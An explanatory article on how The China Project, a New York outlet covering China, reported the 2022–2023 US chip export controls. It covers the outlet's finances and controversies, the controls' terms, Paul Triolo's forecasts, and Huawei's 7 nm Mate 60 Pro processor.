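# The China Project on US chip export controls and the US-China technology rivalry

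## The outlet, its writers and the terms of the chip rules

The China Project was an English-language news outlet in New York that covered China for readers abroad. It began as a newsletter in 2016 under the name SupChina, took its new name on 1 September 2022 and closed in November 2023. During those last fourteen months, the United States cut China off from the most advanced computer chips. The US Commerce Department issued its first rules covering all of China on 7 October 2022 (the October 2022 controls) and widened them on 17 October 2023 (the October 2023 expansion). Because the outlet closed soon afterwards, its coverage shows what informed people expected before anyone could know the results.

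Anla Cheng, a Chinese-American investor who had worked at Goldman Sachs and later ran her own investment firm, founded the company in 2015. Its editor-in-chief, Jeremy Goldkorn, had lived in China for twenty years and started Danwei, a website on Chinese media that Chinese censors blocked and the *Financial Times* later bought. Kaiser Kuo, who ran the podcasts, brought the Sinica Podcast, a discussion programme on Chinese affairs that he and Goldkorn had started in Beijing in 2010. Until 2016, Kuo was director of international communications at Baidu, the Chinese search company that released one of China's first rivals to ChatGPT in 2023. His former job there is relevant to the outlet's AI coverage.

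The China Project (2022) said it had changed its name from "SupChina" because, after a trade war, a pandemic and a war in Europe, the old name no longer conveyed "the seriousness of our subject matter". By its own count, the outlet then reached more than two million people a month and published over 2,000 articles a year.

Subscriptions paid for little of this. SupChina's *Offering Memorandum* (2021), a document for small investors, reports 2020 income of $246,528 from events, $127,425 from subscriptions ($99,014 elsewhere in the document), $97,559 from sponsorship and $59,125 from media production. Operating expenses were $2.1 million, leaving an operating loss of about $1.6 million, and the company's auditor added a "going concern" note, the formal warning that a business may not survive. The company covered the gap with loans, and its founder, Cheng, appears to have been its main backer.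 She and her investment firm had lent $2.93 million of the $4.68 million it had borrowed in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and she held 78% of the votes.

By the autumn of 2022 The China Project was selling three levels of membership. New subscribers would pay $120 a year for articles, newsletters and podcast transcripts, $1,000 to add a database of Chinese companies and a news archive, and $5,000 for private calls with analysts and custom research. The two more expensive levels were meant for investors and executives, for whom a new export rule could be a direct business cost.

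### The accusations and the closure

On 21 October 2022, two weeks after the chip controls came out, lawyers for Shannon Van Sant, who was The China Project's business editor for about two months in 2020, sent a complaint about the outlet to the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress. They argued that there was "a reasonable belief" that the Chinese government had influenced the outlet, and that the outlet was acting as a foreign power's agent. Ben Smith (2022) broke the story on the news site Semafor in *A former employee’s complaint prompts Republican calls to investigate The China Project*. Two Republican members of Congress, Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Chris Smith, told Semafor that the outlet should have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people working for foreign interests to disclose that work.

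Van Sant declared under oath that she had clashed with her editors when she wanted to write more about human rights abuses, and that Cheng had told her to promote a book by an American consultant whom Chinese state media favoured. She also stated that, at a staff meeting in June 2020, Cheng reported a tip from the China Association for Science and Technology in Beijing that US authorities were wrongly investigating a Chinese scientist, and told staff, "We have to protect him." The outlet dismissed Van Sant the same day. Ben Smith judged that her declaration contained no strong evidence of a Chinese government role, and noted that she did not claim it did. James Palmer, an editor at *Foreign Policy* who had criticised the outlet's human rights coverage, told Smith that he saw no evidence for the "foreign agent" charge either.

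Goldkorn replied in The China Project's *A response to baseless allegations* (2022). He wrote that the outlet had hired Van Sant to cover business and fired her for poor performance. He also wrote that no investor, executive or board member had ever tried to steer his coverage for political purposes, and that the charge rested on the Asian ethnicity of the founder and half the staff. He added that China had blocked the site since July 2018 and that officials there accused it of working for Washington. Ben Smith supports this last point, quoting a headline in which the *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, called the outlet a "West-backed anti-China organization".

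A second set of charges concerned money. In December 2022 Philip Lenczycki (2022) wrote for the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, that more than twenty organisations with possible links to the Chinese Communist Party or its influence groups had sponsored the outlet or worked with it. Much of the article is hedged with "may have" and "appears". Its more definite items include a 2021 film screening that the China-United States Exchange Foundation paid to sponsor. In 2018 a commission that advises Congress had linked this Hong Kong foundation to Chinese influence work. If Lenczycki is right, the sponsorship seems at odds with The China Project's statement of principles, *Why we care*, which said the outlet took no money from any organisation affiliated with any government. The sponsorship is still far from proof that a sponsor influenced an article.

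Lenczycki and Van Sant both pointed to Clarence Kwan, a director of both the company and, earlier, a Chinese association for the diaspora that later merged into the Party's "United Front" network. Kwan said the title was honorary and carried no duties, and that his involvement ended before the merger. The outlet's lawyers said his involvement also ended before he joined the company's board. Lenczycki found archived pages of the association that listed Kwan for terms running to 2021, which would contradict the lawyers' dates. Kwan had lent the company $150,000, about 3% of its convertible notes. Neither the complaint, as Semafor described it, nor Lenczycki's article named a story about chips.

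A year later, Goldkorn and his colleagues announced the outlet's closure in The China Project's *Some sad news*, which China Briefing's *The China Project Media Company Announces Closure* dates to 6 November 2023. They wrote that accusations from both countries had brought "enormous legal costs" and, far worse, had made it harder to attract investors, advertisers and sponsors. A source of funding they had counted on fell through that week. The chief executive, Bob Guterma, put more emphasis on wider economic and political conditions. Pollard's *‘The China Project’ media company shuts due to funding problem* reports that he told Reuters, "We do not have a business model problem," and blamed "economic and geopolitical headwinds" for a drop in investor interest over six months.

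The accusations probably hurt the company, but they cannot be the whole explanation. In 2020, two years before the complaint, it spent about four times what it earned, and Ben Smith observed in October 2022 that its own filings showed it running out of money. The company depended on new investment, and by 2023 China itself made investors nervous. In *And I’m back! Miss me?*, Kuo announced the Sinica Podcast's return after three months, with sponsorship from the University of Wisconsin.

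### The people who wrote about chips

Two staff writers matter most for the news coverage. Nadya Yeh was a senior editor with a master's degree from Columbia University's Global Thought programme and had done research at the China Institute, according to The China Project. Eduardo Jaramillo studied history and East Asian studies, then earned a master's degree in Asian studies at Georgetown University. He later wrote for The Wire China, another specialist publication, about China's attempts to build its own chipmaking machines, according to his author page there, *Eduardo Jaramillo*. Neither biography mentions technical training, which is normal for policy reporters, so the quality of their articles on engineering questions depends on the specialists they consulted.

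Paul Triolo, the outlet's main columnist on the subject, spent more than 25 years in the US government, working mainly on China's rise as a technological and cyber power, according to his ChinaFile biography. He then built a technology policy practice at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. By the time of the October 2022 controls, he was senior vice president for China at Albright Stonebridge Group, a Washington consultancy that is now part of DGA Group. His columns for the outlet covered Alibaba's chip designs, American subsidies for chip factories, the export controls, memory chips and Chinese generative AI.

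A note on Triolo's contributor page, The Wire China's *Paul Triolo*, discloses that Albright Stonebridge advises companies, including semiconductor firms. Its parent firm, DGA Group, describes part of its work in *Commercial Diplomacy* as "advocating for policy changes that benefit business operations and interests". Triolo is the lead adviser for several clients, according to The Cairo Review's *Paul Triolo*. Export controls cost chip companies sales in China, so a consultancy with such clients has a commercial reason to want the controls narrow, and a columnist on its staff has a reason to dwell on their costs. The firm also treated his journalism as publicity. On 7 October 2022, the day the controls came out, it promoted his latest column in a press release, DGA Group's *Paul Triolo on what new U.S. chip rules mean for businesses* (2022).

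Triolo's business interest does not make him wrong. Someone who talks to chip companies every week will often know sooner than a reporter which rule will constrain them and where. But readers need to know about the interest to decide how much independent support a claim requires, especially a forecast that nobody can check yet. The biography that The China Project ran with his columns gave his employer and title but did not mention that the firm had semiconductor clients. A reader who had never heard of Albright Stonebridge could easily have taken it for a think tank.

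The China Project's chip coverage included short news reports, such as Yeh's on Beijing's restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. It also included question-and-answer interviews, such as Jaramillo's with Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group on the October 2023 expansion, as well as a weekly diary of coming events, brief explanatory videos and podcasts. Non-subscribers could read a limited selection, while paying members could read all articles and transcripts. Readers can also use a piece's format to judge whose claims it contains. In a news report, the writer mostly relays what officials, companies and analysts have said, while the judgements in an interview or column are those of the guest or columnist. A forecast by Triolo is therefore evidence of what Triolo thought, but only weak evidence of what the newsroom thought.

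### The vocabulary of the rules

Much of this writing assumes readers already know the terms. In the column his firm promoted, Triolo warned that Washington might "extend extraterritorial export controls under the foreign direct product rule" to Chinese research centres, a warning that would inform a trade lawyer but mean little to most other people.

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries up to tens of billions of transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing. Factories make chips by the hundred on round wafers. The industry names each generation of the manufacturing process, or node, in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), such as 28 nm, 14 nm, 7 nm and 5 nm. These numbers once matched a measurable part of the transistor. They are now closer to brand names, but a lower number still means a more advanced chip, with more transistors in the same area and more computation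 for the same electricity. In October 2022, the leading chipmakers, in Taiwan and South Korea, were moving from 5 nm to 3 nm.

Logic chips, such as the main processor in a phone, perform calculations. Memory chips store data, either while a device is working on it (DRAM) or after the power goes off (NAND flash). American officials set separate limits for each type. Among Chinese companies, SMIC manufactures logic chips to other firms' designs, YMTC makes NAND and CXMT makes DRAM.

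A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a logic chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers developed it to draw images for video games. Training an AI model requires much the same arithmetic on an enormous scale, so GPUs from the American company Nvidia became the standard equipment for AI. Developers train a large model on thousands of GPUs together, so how fast the chips exchange data matters as well as how fast each one calculates.

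Yield is the share of manufactured chips without defects, and it largely determines whether a process is commercially viable. The cost of a usable chip is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of good chips on it. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 500 chips. Each good chip costs about $22 at a yield of 90%, $40 at 50%, and $100 at 20%. A factory may therefore be able to make an advanced chip but not at a competitive price, and its yield can't be inferred from a single working phone.

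In lithography, a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a wafer. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm in their most advanced versions. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can draw much finer lines in one exposure. In 2022 and 2023 the Dutch company ASML was the only firm selling EUV machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, had not let it ship any to China. Chinese factories had DUV machines. A manufacturer can use these to make 7 nm chips by splitting one fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn, but each extra pass takes time and risks misalignment, which lowers the yield.

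The American rules rely mainly on two legal instruments. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which companies may sell American technology only with a licence. A listing is not a complete embargo, since the department can grant licences, and it granted some to Huawei's suppliers. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. A factory in Taiwan that uses American machines or design software may need permission from Washington to sell a chip to a Chinese customer, even if the chip never enters the United States. The rule has a wide reach because almost every advanced chip factory in the world depends on some American equipment.

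Washington first combined these instruments against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could still make chips that Huawei designed. In May 2020 the department used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools, and in August it extended the restriction to other companies' chips bound for Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The October 2022 controls moved from single companies to China's advanced computing and chipmaking as a whole, and added a US persons rule, which requires Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. The October 2023 expansion closed gaps that chip designers had since found.

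## The October 2022 export controls and the argument over decoupling

The China Project began covering the October 2022 controls before they came out. In August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, that they would need licences to sell their most powerful GPUs to China. When Triolo wrote *New U.S chip rules could be very bad*, the column his employer promoted, he expected the detailed rules within days. The column focused on AI. Chinese supercomputers were starting to use the same GPUs that train commercial AI models, and the Pentagon worried that these machines would help design weapons such as hypersonic missiles. Washington could do little about China's supply of data or programmers, he wrote, but it could restrict the hardware.

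Triolo doubted that the restriction was wise, because if American firms left the market, a British company such as Graphcore could sell China its own AI chips. He also expected Washington to restrict TSMC's manufacturing for Chinese chip designers, as it later did, because a ban on Nvidia's chips would make little sense if those designers could still have TSMC make replacements.

### The $4.8 billion estimate

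The column also estimated that American companies might lose $4.8 billion. Nvidia had warned investors that the licence requirement could cost it $400 million. Triolo divided this by Nvidia's 2021 revenue from China, $7.1 billion, and got 5.6%. He then applied that percentage to all chip sales to China in 2021, which he gave as $85.4 billion.

He admitted that this was a "back-of-the-napkin" sum, but it also compares a three-month figure, $400 million, with a twelve-month one, $7.1 billion. Nvidia's filing, which Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes, gives the $400 million as potential Chinese sales within the outlook for a single quarter, and Triolo himself described it as a hit to quarterly revenue. Four such quarters come to $1.6 billion, or about 22.5% of Nvidia's China revenue.

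Using 22.5% in the rest of the calculation gives a loss of $19.2 billion, which is not credible because most of the $85.4 billion had nothing to do with AI. By Triolo's own figures, Qualcomm, Intel and Texas Instruments accounted for $53.6 billion of it. Qualcomm mostly sells chips for phones, and Texas Instruments sells simple chips for cars and factories. The two errors push the answer in opposite directions, which is why $4.8 billion looks reasonable. The data could support only a loss of up to $1.6 billion a year for Nvidia, plus whatever AMD lost, minus whatever Nvidia earned by selling weaker chips instead.

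Nvidia's Chinese business then grew. According to Fortune (2025), customers with billing addresses in China bought $3.7 billion of its products in one quarter of 2024, more than half of what it had earned there in all of 2021. They bought $2.8 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Demand for AI chips had grown sharply, and Nvidia was selling China versions weak enough to stay within the rules. Its loss from the restrictions is the difference between those sales and what it could have sold without them. That difference is probably far larger than anyone guessed in 2022, but nobody can observe it.

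### The eve of the rules and the first report

On 6 October, the day before the announcement, Triolo joined a live recording that The China Project published as *What does the CHIPS Act mean for U.S.-China semiconductor competition?* The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden had signed that August, set aside about $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. The other guest was Rory Murphy of the US-China Business Council, which represents more than 250 American companies that do business with China. Some of those companies, like Triolo's clients, stood to lose from the controls.

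Triolo told listeners to expect restrictions the next morning on chipmaking equipment for nodes "around 14 nanometers". He was right, largely because the Commerce Department had already written to some toolmakers and most people who followed the industry knew. He added that phones, cars and data centres all used chips of roughly that level. Murphy credited the Biden administration with surprising businesses less often than its predecessor had. Less than three weeks later, Triolo reported that the lack of any comment period had surprised much of the industry.

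Yeh's news report for The China Project, *New U.S. chip rules*, followed on 10 October. She reported that Washington had put 31 companies, including the memory maker YMTC, on its Unverified List of firms whose reliability American officials have not been able to check. Firms on this list can later be added to the Entity List. The top Chinese chipmakers lost about $8.6 billion in market value that day. Reportedly, no ally had committed to similar rules, which Yeh noted could weaken the controls in the long term. Jim Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said the measures would "set the Chinese back years".

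The report is accurate and quick, but it never mentions AI. The closest it comes is a quotation from Triolo about high-performance computing. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, had announced the controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), where a senior bureau official cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. Someone who read only Yeh would have thought the controls were aimed at Chinese chipmaking in general. Readers needed Triolo's columns to learn what the chips were for, and since Yeh also quoted him, the outlet was relying heavily on one outside expert.

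### What the rules restricted

Triolo explained the rules on 25 October in The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same*. Despite its headline, the article has little about phones or cars and is mainly a careful account of two sets of restrictions.

One set of controls covered the chips themselves, requiring a licence for any chip that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips very fast. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen, who ran a project on AI governance there, gave the limits as 300 trillion operations per second and 600 gigabytes per second. The second condition targeted chips built to work together in large numbers, as AI training requires, and left out those for video game consoles. The foreign direct product rule extended the licence requirement to foreign-made chips.

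The other set of controls applied to any factory in China that made chips beyond certain thresholds. Triolo matched each threshold to the Chinese company he thought it was meant for.

| Type of chip | Threshold | Main Chinese target |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14 nm or below | SMIC |
| NAND memory | 128 layers or more | YMTC |
| DRAM memory | 18 nm half-pitch or less | CXMT |

NAND makers stack memory cells in layers, so more layers mean more storage in the same area. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated lines on a DRAM chip, so a smaller half-pitch means denser memory. The bureau's threshold for logic chips used nanometres, but it also specified the newer types of transistor that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it.

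All three companies had already reached these levels. The bureau would by default refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories above the thresholds and would decide case by case for foreign-owned ones. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which all had plants in China, appeared to have a year's grace. Triolo pointed out that this was little comfort to companies that plan their technology five to ten years ahead.

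He considered the US persons rule the most important part, because it threatened factories that were already running. A ban on new machines stops a chipmaker from advancing, but its existing lines can keep running. Those lines need constant maintenance, because machines that etch, deposit and measure layers a few atoms thick drift out of adjustment. The toolmakers' engineers, often stationed at the factory, repair the machines and update their software. Once the engineers needed licences they were unlikely to get, the American toolmakers withdrew their staff from YMTC, CXMT and SMIC, and apparently from many other Chinese plants.

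The controls had a new legal basis. Earlier rules had generally required Americans to get a licence only if they knew their work helped a weapons programme. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China mixed civilian and military industry so thoroughly that an American supplier often could not know. It therefore required a licence for shipping, arranging or servicing equipment for advanced Chinese chip production, whatever the final use. But it published no list of the factories concerned, so a company had to work out for itself whether a customer was making anything beyond the thresholds, and one advanced production line could bring a whole plant under the rule. The safe course was to stop all support until lawyers had checked. The bureau seems not to have expected this, since it estimated that the rule's main provision on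 US persons would bring in five extra licence applications a year.

### Short-term pain and long-term gain

Triolo suggested in the same article that the controls might bring China's chip industry "short-term pain" and "long-term gain". He reasoned that every extension of American law to foreign goods gives foreign companies a reason to remove American technology from their products. Over time, Chinese factories would find suppliers that Washington could not control. In the podcast he had also said that American companies such as Nvidia, Qualcomm and Intel might innovate less if they lost their Chinese revenue, which funds part of their research.

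Allen responded to a version of this argument that critics had made in September, when only the letters to Nvidia and AMD were public. They argued that Chinese designers of AI chips could not win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and could not improve their products without customers, so a ban on Nvidia would give them those customers. Allen accepted the logic but argued that it failed under the October rules, which also cut off each later step. A Chinese designer with new customers would still need design software, and the three leading suppliers were based largely in the United States. It would also need a factory, and any foreign factory that made its advanced AI chips risked losing access to American equipment. A Chinese factory could not buy that equipment, and a Chinese company that tried to build it could not buy American components. The pressure on foreign factories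 worked at once, and by 25 October TSMC had suspended production for Biren, one of the Chinese GPU designers that Triolo had named as a possible beneficiary.

Allen supported the controls but described them more harshly than most critics did. He wrote that Washington was "strangling with an intent to kill" and wanted to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level, whereas Triolo described an attempt to freeze it there. Allen's report had funding from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had long urged Washington to compete harder with China in AI. This funding, like Triolo's clients, is relevant to weighing the two men's arguments.

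Allen and Triolo disagreed less than this suggests about how hard it would be for China to catch up. Allen thought a Chinese equipment industry would have to repeat seven decades of American work. Triolo said on the podcast that money alone would not be enough, since the leading toolmakers had spent decades training engineers and refining their processes. The two differed mainly over suppliers in other countries. If Japanese and Dutch companies kept supplying China, the American controls would mostly transfer business to them. Allen listed this among the gaps in the policy, along with Chinese companies' data centres abroad, from which they might smuggle chips home, and an underfunded enforcement office.

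He later also argued, in TIME's *China Is Striking Back in the Tech War With the U.S* (2023), that China had been trying to replace foreign chip technology since at least 2015, so the controls could not have caused that effort and only made it harder. This is true of government policy but less so of the companies. As Triolo had said on the podcast, Chinese firms left to themselves would buy the best technology available, which was usually foreign. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell after the October 2023 expansion, gives figures that support Triolo. In 2021 Chinese suppliers provided less than 8% of the country's chipmaking equipment, and the state chip funds had put only about 4% of their money into that sector. Few Chinese factories had much reason to act on the slogan of self-reliance in equipment. But by December 2022, two months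 after the controls, YMTC was inviting bids from Chinese toolmakers.

Fortune reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still making the "long-term gain" argument in 2025. He has an obvious commercial interest in it. Whether China has gained overall depends largely on what its factories and AI companies built afterwards.

### "Globalization is over"

In December Washington added more Chinese companies to the Entity List, including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's main maker of lithography machines. Triolo responded with his bleakest column, The China Project's *The U.S. deals another blow to China’s chip industry*, which ran under the line "Globalization is over". He relied mainly on comments by C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, who had complained that politics had "distorted the entire market". TSMC had lost 15–20% of its revenue when it stopped supplying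 Huawei, and it now had to investigate its customers to check whether their designs broke American limits.

Beijing's early responses were modest. On 12 December the World Trade Organization circulated a Chinese complaint against the controls. Triolo called it largely symbolic, because the procedure is slow and American officials replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. According to press reports that Triolo relied on, the government was also preparing nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion by his conversion) in tax breaks and other incentives, probably including help for companies that bought Chinese-made equipment. The new chip fund that Shivakumar and his colleagues describe for 2023 was smaller, at 300 billion yuan, although local governments added large sums of their own.

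Triolo also accused Washington of abandoning its own principle. He wrote that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described American policy in September as "small yard, high fence", but that the government had "cast a very wide net". The date seems wrong, because the phrase does not appear in the prepared text of Sullivan's September speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). In that speech, Sullivan said the United States would no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and would keep "as large of a lead as possible". He adopted the slogan on 12 October, five days after the controls, saying "We are now implementing it" in a speech also published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022).

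The two speeches are hard to reconcile. A small yard needs a boundary, and a government that wants the largest possible lead will always find a reason to move it outwards. The controls could also expand without any new rule. Before they came out, Triolo had asked whether Washington would release older chips as technology advanced. Allen expected it to keep the thresholds where they were. The banned chips made up a small part of the market in 2022, but that part would grow every year if the thresholds stayed fixed as chips improved.

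The two countries' industries were separating at the most advanced level, and companies on both sides had begun to plan for the separation to spread, but analysts disputed whether this was decoupling. Allen wrote in 2022 that it was not, "(yet)", and in 2023 that China's own plan to do without foreign suppliers deserved the word more. Shivakumar and his colleagues at CSIS saw "no way back" to the old supply chain, but they also called the small yard an aspiration, given the many gaps in the controls. The claim that "globalization is over" was too strong. Even Wei, in the remarks Triolo quoted, conceded that "destroying" might be too strong a word for what had happened to globalization's benefits. Nvidia's later sales show how much trade survived below the thresholds.

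### Four forecasts

Triolo wrote on 25 October that the prospects of Japan and the Netherlands joining the controls "appear dim at present". Both governments announced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, as Allen recounts in TIME. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States together supplied roughly 90% of the equipment used in the world's chip factories, so this was Triolo's most important forecast, and it proved wrong within five months. By October 2023, the introduction to The China Project's interview *The latest U.S. chip export controls* described new American rules as bringing Washington into line with the Dutch and Japanese ones. Triolo was right that the allies were reluctant. Their rules covered fewer products, did not name China as a country of concern, and took effect slowly enough for Chinese factories to stock up on Dutch and Japanese machines.

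He also reported, citing one unnamed executive, that a company like YMTC could operate for "at most three months" without software and other updates from toolmakers. Apple dropped YMTC as a possible supplier, and the company reportedly laid off a tenth of its staff. But state-backed investors put in a reported $7.1 billion, and YMTC was still bringing out new generations of memory in 2025. The forecast assumed a complete cut-off, so it was never strictly tested. Chinese chipmakers had stockpiled parts, some equipment continued to arrive under American licences, and smugglers brought in more. Still, the forecast was badly wrong as a guide to what would happen to YMTC, and the outlet's paying readers, some of them investors, might well have acted on it.

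Triolo's third forecast was a "substantial" impact on American toolmakers. He cited Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines and had told investors that it could lose up to $2.5 billion in 2023. China's share of Lam's revenue fell from 31% in the financial year to June 2022 to 26% in the next. It then jumped to 42% in the year to June 2024, as Chinese factories rushed to buy machines for the older nodes that the rules still allowed. Lam clearly kept its Chinese market, but it is difficult to say how much the controls cost the company, because a worldwide slump in memory chips also hurt it in 2023. Lam could suffer later if the Chinese toolmakers that the controls have encouraged learn to make the same machines.

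Triolo was closer on retaliation. In October he noted that others had suggested rare earths and battery minerals as weapons, and he pointed to less obvious ones, such as display screens and older chips. In December he called minerals a "potentially strong" tool, but said using them would hurt Chinese firms and speed up the search for other suppliers. Beijing's first step, in May 2023, was to bar operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron. In July it announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. Triolo had described this method, though he had not listed either metal.

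Allen dismissed the July measure as a warning shot. Other countries could produce both metals, and he thought China could hurt the United States only by hurting itself more. Later events have supported his judgement less than Triolo's. In December 2024, a day after another round of American chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it required licences to export several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to halt production for lack of parts.

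## Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, SMIC and the October 2023 expansion

On 29 August 2023, less than eleven months after the October 2022 controls, Huawei began taking orders for the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the controls, was visiting China at the time. According to The China Project's *Huawei's latest smartphone defies U.S. export restrictions* (2023), the research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and identified its processor, the Kirin 9000s, as a 7 nm chip. Huawei's HiSilicon unit designed the chip and SMIC made it, although Washington had meant its rules to stop Chinese factories at 14 nm.

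American sanctions had cut Huawei's share of the world phone market from nearly 20% in 2020 to 4% in 2022. Now its suppliers were telling Chinese media that it planned to make 15–17 million of the new phones. SMIC's ability to make a 7 nm chip was less of a surprise. Triolo had said in October 2022 that SMIC could do so with its existing tools, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that year that SMIC was already shipping some (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*). Outsiders did not know whether SMIC could make millions of complicated phone processors at a tolerable cost, which depended mainly on yield.

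### The rumoured yield

Triolo told the outlet that SMIC's yields would be lower than on its older chips. He thought both companies probably saw the processor as a "stopgap" until China had something like EUV lithography, which was "still some years off". Douglas Fuller, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, cited industry rumours of a yield below 10%, which he called "terrible", and said the Chinese state was paying for the waste.

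A few days later SemiAnalysis called the 10% figure "nonsense". Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, wrote that their contacts in China put SMIC's defect density at about 0.14, roughly twice TSMC's on its comparable or newer processes. They thought the transistors in TechInsights' images looked too clean for a failing process. They also noted that performance varied little between Mate 60 Pro phones. A manufacturer short of good chips usually relaxes its tests to accept weaker ones, which makes its phones vary more.

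Chipmakers measure defect density in defects per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, the simplest model gives the yield as e<sup>−AD</sup>, where A is the chip's area and D the defect density. For a chip of 1.4 square centimetres, about the size of Huawei's 2025 phone processor, a density of 0.14 gives a yield of 82%. A yield of 10% would require a density of about 1.6, more than ten times as high. The formula doesn't account for chips that work but run too slowly or use too much power. Patel and colleagues admitted that they did not know how many such chips SMIC was making, and that this mattered more.

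Neither side had measured the yield, and both relied partly on hearsay. SemiAnalysis offered physical evidence, but it was also arguing in the same article that the controls were failing, and it listed tougher ones. Huawei's production plans also suggest that Fuller's figure was too low. If a wafer holds about 500 such chips, a 10% yield leaves 50 good ones, and 15 million phones would need 300,000 wafers, or 25,000 a month for a year. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's first 7 nm factory to make about 30,000 wafers a month, but not until some time after mid-2024. The yield was therefore probably well above 10%. The China Project labelled the figure a rumour, but did not return to the question in its longer article on the phone, published ten days after SemiAnalysis's.

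### How DUV machines make 7 nm chips

The best DUV machines, which work with a film of water between the lens and the wafer, print 28 nm-class features in one exposure. To make finer features, a chipmaker can split a pattern across several exposures, or it can print a row of temporary ridges, coat their sides with a thin film and then dissolve the ridges. This leaves two thin walls in place of each ridge, which halves the spacing. Repeating the process on those walls halves it again. Ahmad and Wagner infer from cross-sections of a later SMIC process that SMIC printed lines 128 nm apart and ended with lines 32 nm apart.

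Each round adds coating and etching steps and usually more masks (the stencils that carry the pattern). Extra exposures also take up time on the lithography machines. Patel and colleagues assumed 60 exposures per wafer and 15 machines that each make 165 exposures an hour, or roughly 30,000 wafers a month if the machines never stop. At 90 exposures per wafer, the same machines could process about 20,000.

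For a future 5 nm process, they estimated that working without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55–60%. Since lithography is about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, the total would rise by about 20%, before any yield loss. A commercial manufacturer with EUV-equipped rivals could hardly accept that increase, but a subsidised one could. SMIC was also repeating what others had already done. TSMC had used DUV machines of the same series, which SMIC could still buy, for its first 7 nm process, at more than 100,000 wafers a month.

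### What the company records added

On 22 September The China Project published a fuller investigation, *Huawei's made-in-China smartphone has Washington scratching its head*, which traced the phone's other parts through Chinese corporate records. Huawei's investment arm, Hubble Technology Venture Capital, had invested in dozens of technology companies since 2019. One of them, Beijing OnMicro Electronics, made the module that sends and receives the phone's 5G signals. In earlier models that part had come from American suppliers such as Qorvo and Skyworks. The transceiver came from Guangzhou Runxin, whose backers included funds that the Guangzhou city government had invested in.

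Other organisations had found much of this first. TechInsights identified the parts, Bloomberg named Runxin as a supplier, and *The Wall Street Journal* had reported a year earlier that Huawei's stakes gave it priority over a supplier's other customers. The records added who owned the companies that made the parts, which linked the teardown to Chinese industrial policy. They could not show whether OnMicro would have succeeded without Hubble's money, and none of the companies answered questions. Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, said that Huawei "very likely" needed the state's funding of SMIC, which received 1.95 billion yuan ($267 million) in subsidies in 2022. She added that whether the policy had worked depended on whether the results were worth the cost.

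Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights gave an "early estimate" that the Mate 60 Pro had about 50% more Chinese-made content than previous Huawei phones. This is a relative increase, so a Chinese share of 40%, for example, would have risen to 60%, but Hutcheson gave no starting figure. The memory chips were still South Korean, from a stock that Huawei had built up before the 2020 sanctions.

Washington could put OnMicro and Runxin on the Entity List only once it knew about them. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, Triolo's former employer, told the outlet that a Chinese start-up might exist for a month and then "show up in a different office". A group of Republicans in Congress, led by Michael McCaul, wanted to cut Huawei and SMIC off from the American financial system. Triolo called this a "nuclear option" and thought the Biden administration was unlikely to support it, because it would end a diplomatic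 thaw and invite retaliation against American companies. The October 2023 expansion did not include the financial cutoff.

Raimondo told a House hearing that week, "We don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven-nanometer at scale." She was describing only what American officials knew, and the reassurance did not last, because Huawei went on to release two more generations of phone processor made on the same SMIC process.

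### The October 2023 expansion

Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group disagreed with the many readers who saw the new rules of 17 October as a response to the phone. In an interview with Jaramillo for The China Project, she said that nobody writes more than 400 pages of regulation in a few weeks and that the text was probably "nearly fully baked" when the phone appeared. She thought officials had used the first anniversary of the controls to extend them, though she saw provisions aimed at SMIC's progress.

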